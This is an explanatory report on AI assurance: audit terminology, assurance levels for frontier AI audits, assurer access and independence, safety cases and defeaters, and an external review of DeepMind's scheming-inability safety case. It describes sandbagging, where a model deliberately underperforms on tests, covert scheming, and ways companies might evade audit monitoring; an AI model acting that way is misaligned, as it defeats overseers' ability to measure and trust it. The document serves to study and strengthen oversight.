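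PwC UK (2025) is more careful, but its label is still ambiguous. When it launched "Assurance for AI", it distinguished its formal independent assurance from its existing work advising clients and testing their AI tools. The name, however, covers services that provide independent assurance "and other related solutions", so a client could truthfully say it had bought "Assurance for AI" from PwC without having an assurance report.

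These examples show sellers using words loosely, but not that buyers were misled, and experienced buyers may discount such claims. The argument about over-reliance is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on evidence of harm.

One objection is that law and trade usage have already settled what these terms mean in practice. An employer in New York City has to publish a "bias audit", whether or not ISO would call it an audit. A provider in the EU may have to carry out a "conformity assessment" on its own product. Accountants will keep calling SOC 2 an examination. Even ISO pairs two of the terms in the title of ISO/IEC 42006, which refers to bodies "providing audit and certification". Anyone who insisted on a stricter vocabulary would have to keep translating it into the terms used in contracts and statutes.

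The objection is right about what any single author can change, but "settled" is too strong. Each field has settled its own usage, and the usages conflict, so "attestation" means one thing to an accountant and another to ISO. The title of ISO/IEC 42006 is also weak support for the objection, because it would not need both "audit" and "certification" if they were the same thing.

A better reply is that a report can answer the six questions under any label. The X-ray vendor could write: "In March 2026 our own engineers tested version 4.0 on 10,000 stored images from emergency departments. Our target was to detect 85% of lung cancers, and the software detected 90%. The result applies only to this version. No outside body has checked the result, and no regulator has approved the software on the basis of it." A hospital that wants the software for patients referred by GPs could immediately see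 from this statement that the vendor tested the wrong patients, whether the vendor called it an audit, an assessment or an assurance report. Desai would add what the assessor left out. This belongs under the second question, and vendors have the least reason to mention it.

The statement helps only people who read it, though, and more people see the label than the report. A press release will repeat "certified" and omit the version number. For most of these terms, the six answers matter more than the label, and an employer can keep publishing a "bias audit" if it explains that the tool was not required to reach a particular score. "Certified" should be used more strictly, because buyers treat it as a reason to stop asking questions. A vendor should use it only when an independent body has decided that something met a stated requirement, and should say in the same sentence what was certified.

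## How much confidence an assurance report can carry

One assurer may reach a favourable conclusion about the X-ray software after an afternoon with the vendor's documents, and another may reach the same conclusion after six months repeating the vendor's tests. Accountants therefore state a level of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence to place in the conclusion. They use two levels, and AI researchers have proposed four for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. A favourable report at any level should give readers little confidence if the assurer would have written it whatever the evidence showed.

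### Limited and reasonable assurance

An accountant giving reasonable assurance does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, but the conclusion is still not certain. Limited assurance is weaker because the accountant does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong.

Suppose the vendor reports that its software detected 90% of the lung cancers in a test:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
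|---|---|---|
| What the accountant might do | Ask the engineers how they got the figure, check the arithmetic and compare the result with earlier versions | Also rerun the software on a sample of the images and check the diagnoses against hospital records |
| How the conclusion reads | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure is materially misstated | In our opinion, the figure is fairly stated in all material respects |

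In the limited form, the accountant reports only what they found, which depends on how hard they looked. Suppose the vendor ran its test on 100 batches of images and removed the hardest cases from five of them. An accountant who checks five batches at random has a 77% chance of missing all the altered ones. An accountant who checks 45 has about a 5% chance. If neither found an altered batch, both could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention.

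A limited assurance report therefore has to summarise the work behind it, and the hospital should read that summary before the conclusion. Limited assurance ranges from slightly more than trivial confidence to just below reasonable assurance, and accountants don't attach a percentage to either level. They still have to follow up warning signs at the limited level, so if the engineers cannot explain why 300 images are missing, the accountant has to investigate further.

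### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditors still assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company says about itself is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
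| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some inner workings of the main systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, the training data, and any process or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
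| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus the computing hardware and short-notice inspections | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, a team might spend three weeks giving a model hacking tasks, with its safety filters on and then off. The team could report that it found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But it could easily miss an ability that only expert prompting brings out, or a more dangerous model that the company uses internally. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit. They count a review by METR, which evaluates frontier models, among the first examples. METR examined Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

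At AAL-2, the auditors repeat some of the company's tests, read its release checklists and ask staff whether they follow them. They also compare the statistical behaviour of the model they tested with that of the public model to check that they are the same. These checks should reveal whether the company was careless or published only its best results.

Sampling a company's records more thoroughly would not reliably reveal a lie, because a dishonest company could train a second model and keep every record of it from the auditors. At AAL-3, the auditors try to account for all the company's computing power. If it owns 100,000 chips and its disclosed projects explain the use of only 80,000, they will ask about the rest. But the company might have tampered with the software that reports what the chips are doing.

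AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors consider that the company may have corrupted the monitoring itself. They check the hardware, destroying some samples to look for tampering, and other teams try to fool the monitoring. Several audit teams work independently, and whistleblowers can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from the verification of arms control treaties, and think it might one day support an agreement between the US and China. They say that AAL-4 can "rule out" material deception, but "make very unlikely" would be more accurate, since they also admit that a completely new evasion technique could defeat it.

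In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given some investment. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but suggested they might become so in early and late 2027 respectively if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, perhaps defined as those that had come within three months of the state of the art during the previous year.

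Even the audit the paper recommends for the leading companies therefore assumes that the company is not deceiving its auditors. That is a sensible starting point because nothing much better is available yet, but a government deciding whether to trust a company it suspects of lying would need stronger assurance. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and two work for the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, so they stand to benefit from a larger market for audits.

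An AAL describes the confidence behind a finding, whether the finding is good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Higher levels also cover more of the company as well as providing more confidence. Accountants keep coverage and confidence separate, so they can give reasonable assurance about a single number.

Combining breadth with confidence helps auditors avoid abstraction error, because a company may protect its public product well but its model's weights badly. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and a thief who copied them could run it without any safeguards. The combination is less useful to the hospital, which wants high confidence in one narrow claim about the X-ray software and has little interest in the vendor's other products.

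### What the assurer can see

Suppose a language model deliberately does badly on hacking tests, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. An assurer who sees only documents learns what the company tested and what score it recorded. With black-box access, the assurer can question the model and read its answers, but may get the same low score. Grey-box access shows some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access shows all of them, including the weights and the signals that pass through the model as it runs. The assurer can then look for signs that the model recognises a test, or retrain it to see whether its score jumps.

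According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user at the end of 2025. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, likewise finds in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that assurers often struggle to get the systems and documents they need. It hopes demand from buyers will persuade companies to provide this access, but thinks governments may have to act directly.

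Companies have some good reasons to refuse assurers access. If a model's weights were stolen, the company could lose its main asset and criminals could get a model without safeguards. Privacy law may protect the training data, and export controls can forbid showing some information to foreign nationals. An assurer who works for several competitors might also pass secrets between them. But a company with something to hide can give the same reasons, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they are sincere.

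The assurer has secrets too, because its test questions need to stay private just as the government institutes' do.

A secure enclave is meant to protect both the company and the assurer. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read, and the chip can produce a signed statement identifying the program running inside. The company and the assurer agree on a program, then the company loads its encrypted model and the assurer loads encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small models not in commercial use.

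An enclave can show that the agreed test ran on the model the company supplied, but someone still has to check that customers get the same model. Enclaves also work best for questions that both sides can agree on in advance. Older methods may work better when an auditor notices something odd and wants to investigate further. Companies considering a merger already let a small team, bound by confidentiality agreements, read sensitive files in a closed room, and an AI company could do the same for its auditors.

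If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. Otherwise a company could improve its report by hiding the worst evidence.

### Would the assurer have reported bad news?

A favourable report is evidence that a product is good only if a bad product would have been less likely to get one. Suppose a hospital knows that 70 of the 100 products on the market are good and 30 are bad, but not which. Three assurers each examine all 100, and all three approve every good product:

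| Assurer | Bad products approved | Share of approved products that are good |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 of 30 | 96% |
| Lenient | 24 of 30 | 74% |
| Approves everything | 30 of 30 | 70% |

The hospital learns nothing from the third assurer's approval, because it already knew that 70% of the products were good. Yet the three assurers' reports on any approved product might be identical. The hospital therefore has to ask about the assurer as well as the report, especially whether the assurer could have found a serious fault and would have been free to report it.

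Desai, who heads an assurance firm and so has a commercial interest, similarly says that the real test of independence comes when an assessor finds something the developer would rather not hear. The developer may dispute the finding or press the assessor to narrow the scope.

Good assurers may publish few unfavourable reports. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix many problems before the auditors publish, and the UK and US government institutes have already found faults that developers corrected before release. A hospital therefore can't identify a lenient assurer just by counting its favourable reports. It would learn more by asking what the assurer reported in its first draft and what the company then changed.

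### Who pays and who chooses

Most assurers depend on revenue from the companies they assess. If an assurer's largest client dislikes a report, it may hire another assurer. Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, both had outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues conclude from such failures that auditors should not earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as the point where one client threatens its independence. A specialist in frontier AI could hardly stay below that, since there are so few frontier companies.

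A rule against tying payment to the result protects an assurer's independence only a little, because the assurer may still hope for the next contract. Even an assurer that takes no money may need the company's permission to test its next model. Many experts who could do the work own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

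The term "third party" can hide this dependence. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025, Ada Lovelace Institute and Center for Democracy and Technology) calls an assurer that has a contract with the company a second party, and reserves "third party" for assurers without one. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a certifier that the vendor pays can still be a third party. Much of what vendors advertise as third-party assurance is second-party under the paper's stricter definition.

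Members of the public seem to care who provides assurance. UK participants in Thinks Strategy and Insight's study *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* wanted an independent body with technical expertise to do the work, and thought that assurance from a profit-motivated developer alone would not be trustworthy. They might not be satisfied with an outside firm that the developer chose and paid.

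A company that chooses its own assurer can also look for a lenient one. The auditor in Federal News Network has a commercial reason to fear being undercut in this way. But shopping around can mislead buyers even if every assurer is careful. Suppose each assurer approves one in ten bad products, and vendors of bad products try three assurers and publish only the best report. If the assurers' mistakes are independent, about 27% of bad products will get at least one favourable report. The share of approved products that are good then falls from 96% to 90%.

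Secrecy lets a company withhold an assurance report without buyers knowing. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and that companies don't always name them. If companies had to register each engagement before it began, buyers could see which ones had not led to a published report.

### Weak skills and poor tools

An honest assurer may still miss problems. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluations of frontier AI's safety. The work also needs an unusual mix of abilities. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each is needed, which makes it hard for a buyer to know whom to hire.

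The assurer's tools may also be unsound. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, examined "AI governance tools", which include guidance and questionnaires as well as software. It found that more than 38% of the tools contained at least one of three problematic measures. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* presented this as the share of tools that include "faulty fixes", which makes it sound as though more than a third of the tools do not work.

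The figure is seven out of 18. Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international bodies, of which 18 fitted their definition of a governance tool. They counted a tool if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated any of these measures:

- **LIME**, which explains a single decision, such as a refused loan, by making many small changes to the application and fitting a simple formula to the way the answer changes. It can be unstable, giving different explanations of the same decision.
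- **SHAP**, which divides responsibility for a decision among inputs such as income and address, according to how much each one changes the result on average when it joins different combinations of the others. Researchers have shown that a biased model can be built to fool both SHAP and LIME.
- **The four-fifths rule**, or software based on it. Outside employment, in medicine or lending for example, its 80% threshold has no special meaning.

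These concerns are reasonable, but a mention is a very low bar for counting a tool. Chile's standard terms for buying AI qualified because they mention that LIME could be used. A framework from the US Government Accountability Office qualified because it mentions AI Fairness 360, a software collection, as an example of guidance, and one algorithm in that collection cites a 2015 paper that uses the 80% threshold. Singapore's AI Verify is a much stronger case, because its software uses SHAP. The OECD's catalogue counted as one tool, although 15 of its entries involve the disputed measures.

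The finding shows that official guidance often directs people to contested measures. It does not show that 38% of tools give wrong answers, or how often assurers use these measures. With only 18 tools, reclassifying one would move the figure by more than five percentage points. The finding also dates from 2023 and covers mainly government-published tools, so it is weak evidence of what a specialist auditor uses today.

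### Proposed remedies

Accreditation is the most familiar proposal. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. This would help buyers avoid incompetent assurers. But Groves and colleagues' interviewees could not agree on who should run such a scheme, and the paper warns that it is no "silver bullet". Some practitioners also felt that standards limited what they could examine. Strict entry rules would shrink an already small workforce, though Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited specialists do technical work under an accredited lead. The more basic objection is that accreditation mostly deals with skill, which Enron's auditors, as fully qualified accountants, already had.

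A professional body could also deal with its members' conduct. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of members, regular checks on their competence, protected routes for whistleblowers, and published disciplinary decisions. Members would carry insurance against claims for bad work, once insurers offer it. The UK government has asked a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics as a first step.

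A body that depends on its members' fees may be reluctant to discipline them, which is presumably why Partnership on AI wants policymakers to monitor that body. Expulsion would also matter only if buyers refused to hire non-members. Investigators need to see the assurer's files, so contracts would have to allow it. A company that is already hesitant to show confidential information to an assurer may object to investigators seeing it too.

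Brundage and colleagues therefore want an overseer with legal powers, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after Enron. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and sometimes have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. Of these proposals, the overseer would do most to make lenient assurers fear being caught, but a legislature would have to create it, and its standards could fall behind the technology. AI companies or auditors might also come to dominate it, so Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders a large share of the seats on its board and let several governments appoint members. The American precedent is only partly encouraging because, as they acknowledge, financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest.

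Assurers may also keep quiet because they fear a lawsuit. A company whose share price fell after a bad report could sue an auditor that has far less money. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. If that protection were too broad, though, someone harmed by an AI system might be unable to hold either the developer or a careless auditor liable.

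All of this could make assurance more respected without making it more useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and cites New York's law on hiring tools as an example that was too narrow to change much. Even if a strict overseer had ensured that every ratio in the law's bias audits was correct, employers would still have decided for themselves whether the law applied to them.

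None of these remedies stops the company from paying its own assurer. The money could instead come from an industry levy, a regulator-run fund, the businesses that use the models, or insurers. Insurers have a reason to want accurate assurance because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, Partnership on AI points out that insurance mainly covers legal liability, so an insurer has little reason to pay for evidence about harms that nobody can sue over. Insurers also need better assurance before they can price AI risks, so they are unlikely to fund its development.

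A levy would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose the assurers and decide how much work each company needed, and a regulator might do this badly. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence about which arrangement works best and don't recommend one, but they require auditors at AAL-3 to be paid by someone other than the company. Better technology alone will therefore not make that level possible.

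## How evidence is built into an argument for a claim

An assurer who is independent, skilled and free to look at everything still has to reason from the evidence to a conclusion. Suppose an airline wants a language model to answer questions about refunds on its website. The developer tries the model on 1,000 questions that customers asked last quarter, and the airline's staff find four wrong answers. Like the X-ray vendor's test on past images, this test supports a claim about future use only on the assumptions that future customers will ask similar questions, that the staff recognised the wrong answers, and that the model will behave on the website as it did in the test.

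The airline can put these assumptions next to the evidence in an assurance case, so that other people can challenge them. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies for frontier models.

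### The parts of an assurance case

The airline's case might look like this:

| Part | What it does | The airline's version |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | States what the whole argument should establish | Over the next three months, the model will give a wrong answer in no more than 1% of refund conversations |
| Context | Fixes what the words of the claim refer to | Version 3 of the model, on the airline's website, in English; "wrong" means contrary to the refund policy |
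| Sub-claims | Together support the top-level claim | (1) The model gets fewer than 1% of last quarter's questions wrong. (2) Customers will ask much the same questions over the next three months |
| Evidence | Supports a sub-claim with facts | For (1), four errors in 1,000. For (2), two years of records in which the mix of questions barely changed |
| Warrants | Give the reason why each step is justified | From the test to (1): the questions are a random sample and the staff marked the answers correctly. From (1) and (2) to the top: the model behaves on the website as it did in the test |

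The evidence for the first sub-claim is fairly strong. A model that was wrong exactly 1% of the time would make four or fewer errors in 1,000 questions only about 3% of the time. But that calculation depends on the warrant. If the staff noticed only one in three of the wrong answers, the model made 12 errors, an error rate of 1.2%. The airline might therefore ask a second team to mark some of the answers again.

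Assurance cases often leave warrants out, perhaps because they seem too obvious to write down. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument in between. A reader of such a case can see what the tests found but has to guess why the author thought they were the right tests.

### Defeaters and residual doubt

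Suppose a customer-service manager points out that the test used single questions, whereas customers on the website can argue with the model. A customer who insists that someone at the airport promised a refund might get the model to agree. This objection is a defeater because it undercuts the warrant that the model will behave on the website as it did in the test, though it doesn't show that the model makes too many mistakes. A log with 30 wrong answers in the last 1,000 conversations would be a different kind of defeater, since it would be direct evidence against the claim.

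Suppose the developer responds to the manager by testing the model in 500 conversations in which the customer argues, and it gives a wrong answer in 15 of them, or 3%. If a tenth of real customers argue, the overall error rate would be 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.66%. The claim still holds, but by a smaller margin. It now also assumes that no more than about 23% of customers argue, because above that the error rate would pass 1%. The airline should check the actual share, and if it is 30%, the airline will have to improve the model or weaken the claim.

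Some defeaters have no such answer. A strike could cancel hundreds of flights at once and prompt questions unlike any in the airline's records. The airline could narrow its claim to exclude days of mass cancellation and have people answer the questions on those days. Or it could keep the claim and accept a residual doubt, but then it should record what might go wrong, how serious that would be, and why someone with the authority to accept the risk did so. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the airline considered and accepted the doubt or overlooked it.

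Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for such records. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 things to document about each defeater, including who raised it, the reasons for taking it seriously or dismissing it, where it applies, what risk remains and whether it has been resolved. In one example, unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. They would also keep rejected objections, so that a later auditor can see which ones were considered. They have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet tested them with users, so the cards are a sensible checklist, but it is not yet clear whether they improve safety cases.

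### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The case covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded, but it is still a useful example because outsiders have examined it in detail. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of the most capable humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then argued from tests that Gemini lacked these abilities, though the argument would hold if Gemini lacked only one of them.

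*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Before starting, they asked DeepMind what it meant by the top-level claim, and near the end they let it comment on a draft. Otherwise they had little contact with the company. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the logic of every step, listed defeaters, weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for confirmation.

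The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, but they found the case incomplete. The top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the supporting argument covered only harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of roughly $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's employees, who number about 185,000. Many steps also lacked a warrant, which is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

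Several defeaters were also unresolved, including some that DeepMind had raised itself. For example, the model might have deliberately done badly on the tests, and the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. DeepMind acknowledged that such doubts were important but expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

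The reviewers added their own defeaters. To challenge the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, they cited two software failures in which nobody was hiding anything. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is a good objection to DeepMind's broad top-level claim. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they are less relevant to the narrower claim about scheming, although a scheming model might make sabotage look like an accident.

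The reviewers weighed each test result by asking whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness examined much the same thing, namely whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. A model could fail these tests because it was bad at using tools, even if it understood its situation well. The reviewers concluded that the evidence gave "moderate confirmation" that Gemini did not reliably show the behaviours the tests measured, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

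DeepMind's abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the company did not assess how much confidence the argument justified or say which parts were weakest. The reviewers did not give a confidence figure either. They thought assessing confidence was mainly worthwhile once the logic was sound and the defeaters had been addressed.

How serious these findings are depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, under which open questions that are normal in a research paper would be serious faults. They also said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. A developer that published no safety case would have avoided this criticism, so the review is poor evidence that DeepMind was more careless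 than its competitors.

Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. In most of them, developers argue, once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing too dangerous. In older industries, engineers develop the safety case alongside the system, from the first design until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The DeepMind reviewers similarly wanted evidence about how the company developed the model and managed its work. This is a reasonable demand, but meeting it won't bring AI safety cases fully in line with those in older industries. Engineers can usually explain how a design decision makes a wing stronger, whereas AI developers often cannot predict how a training decision will affect a model's behaviour. Until they can, they will have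 to rely heavily on tests.

### Whether anyone understands the argument

In August, two of the reviewers and four other people published *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They worry that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody relying on it understands. They call a good safety case "necessary but not sufficient" as evidence of understanding, and propose two further documents.

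The first, an "Understanding Basis", explains why the available knowledge is good enough for the decision. It includes a search for simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth to be useful. The team tested four assumptions from DeepMind's case, including that human stealth is a fair stand-in for an AI system's, and none qualified as such a simplification.

The second, a "Personal Understanding Statement", comes from the person who has to decide. That person should be able to explain the argument, reason through it, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The airline's manager could reasonably trust a statistician to draw a random sample, but should know that the claim fails if more than 23% of customers argue, because somebody has to notice if the share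 rises above that.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work beside people. They first considered reusing DeepMind's safety case. It was a poor fit, partly because RobotCorp would not accept losses above $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion that the earlier review had taken as severe. They then drafted a case whose top-level claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm over the next three months was below 1 in 10,000. They divided this risk among its possible causes:

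| Cause of harm | Maximum chance over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the AI agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the AI agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The arithmetic is correct, but according to the team's own list of 18 defeaters, the 1-in-10,000 target has no derivation and nobody has assessed confidence in it. Dividing the target into smaller numbers makes it look more rigorous without giving any reason to choose 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. A derivation might have started from the rate at which RobotCorp's existing robots injure people. Much of the evidence that the robots would meet the target was also still "to be gathered".

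The exercise was unfinished, and the team deserves credit for saying so. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on. But the trial is weak evidence that the method improves decisions. The team played all the roles, one author had invented the method, and nobody took the tests of understanding that the team had devised.

### Should confidence be a number?

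The 1% in the airline's claim is how often the model is wrong. Confidence is how sure the airline should be that this claim is true. People disagree about whether to express confidence as a number too.

The main argument for numbers is that they show how doubts add up. Suppose the airline is 95% sure that the staff marked the answers correctly, 90% sure that customers will ask similar questions and 80% sure that few enough of them will argue. If the claim needs all three and they are independent, the airline should be only 68% sure of it. A manager who heard "fairly confident" three times might not realise this. The numbers also show where more work would help, since raising the 80% to 95% would raise confidence in the claim to 81%. The airline could also update the numbers as conversations come in. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026)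 proposes a way to do this while a system is running.

The main objection is that many of the numbers are guesses. The DeepMind reviewers considered scoring the evidence numerically but published no point estimates in their main findings, because the judgements would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. If each of the 11 awareness tests doubled the odds of DeepMind's claim, and all 11 were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 2,048. The reviewers thought there were only about three distinct tests, which would multiply the odds by 8. They also said that the main dispute was over whether the tests measured the right thing, which more precise arithmetic would not settle.

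Another objection is that these methods take too much effort. In a Bayesian belief network, one of the established methods, an assessor estimates how likely each claim is for every combination of the claims beneath it, and five yes-or-no sub-claims have 32 combinations. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) uses data from published case studies to estimate the work that three methods require. One of them, Certus, could require the most decisions in the worst case, but on average it took less effort than Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. This objection may therefore weaken as methods improve, although making a method easier does not improve the assessor's guesses.

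Verbal ratings can hide disagreement, since two reviewers could agree that the evidence gives "moderate" support when one means 60% and the other 85%. Qualitative methods reduce this problem by listing the defeaters that remain, which is more informative than a word or a percentage. Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments, and expect many of the quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI.

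Numbers are most useful where somebody has counted something, such as the airline's wrong answers, and much less useful for expressing doubt about whether a test measures the right ability. Very small risks are especially hard to quantify. To show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of harm in three months is below 1 in 10,000, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month periods without any harm, or 7,500 years. It could run many robots at once, but not that many under the same conditions. Most of the confidence in such a claim has to come from the argument, so a precise percentage would mislead readers about what anyone had measured.

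### Nimrod and "paper safety"

Critics object that safety cases are often paperwork written to persuade. Their best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that was declared safe in a safety case completed in 2005. On 2 September 2006, after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, condemned that safety case. The people who wrote the case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing it became a "tickbox" exercise. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the manufacturer took four years over it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The finished case left 40% of the risks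 without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base did not help write it, and very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. They tended to be written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe, and auditors tended to check the process more than the substance. He also warned that large, colourful diagrams of an argument can dazzle people. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

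An AI developer could easily repeat these mistakes. It has a commercial interest in a favourable conclusion, and its staff may sincerely believe that the model is safe before they start writing. If they look only for supporting evidence, they will find some, and the longer document will make the case look stronger without making the model safer.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable". He recommended making them shorter, writing them with the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry has reviewed and rejected the risk case. His point about operators also applies to AI. The airline's most useful defeater came from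 a manager who knew how customers behave, and the developer might never have thought of it.

The usual reply to the objection is independent challenge, in which someone who did not write the case, and gains nothing from its success, tries to prove it wrong. The DeepMind review shows that this can work, since six part-time reviewers with little access found gaps that affected what the case could support. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, an extract from the inquiry's report, names QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case and still calls that case "a lamentable job from start to finish". An independent reviewer therefore also has to examine the substance of the case, and somebody has to answer the objections before anyone relies on the conclusion. DeepMind's reviewers could publish their objections but could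 not make the company answer them.

Defenders of safety cases also appeal to their history. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies to a critic that Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster because a careful inquiry had concluded that detailed rules alone were not enough. This explains why Britain adopted them, but doesn't show how well they have worked since. *Safety Cases*, a paper subtitled "An Impending Crisis?", found much research on how to structure and review safety cases and very little on whether they make anything safer. An airline or an AI developer that writes a safety case can't yet cite good evidence that writing it reduces risk. Any extra confidence has to come from the specific objections people raised against the claim and how well the developer or airline answered them.

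## How an assured claim should bear on a decision

Assurance helps with a decision only if the claim concerns the choice someone has to make, and if some possible result would lead them to choose differently. For example, an airline might have a convincing case that its language model gives wrong answers in no more than 1% of refund conversations, and still not know whether to let the model pay the refunds itself, because the claim doesn't cover payments.

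### What to settle before gathering evidence

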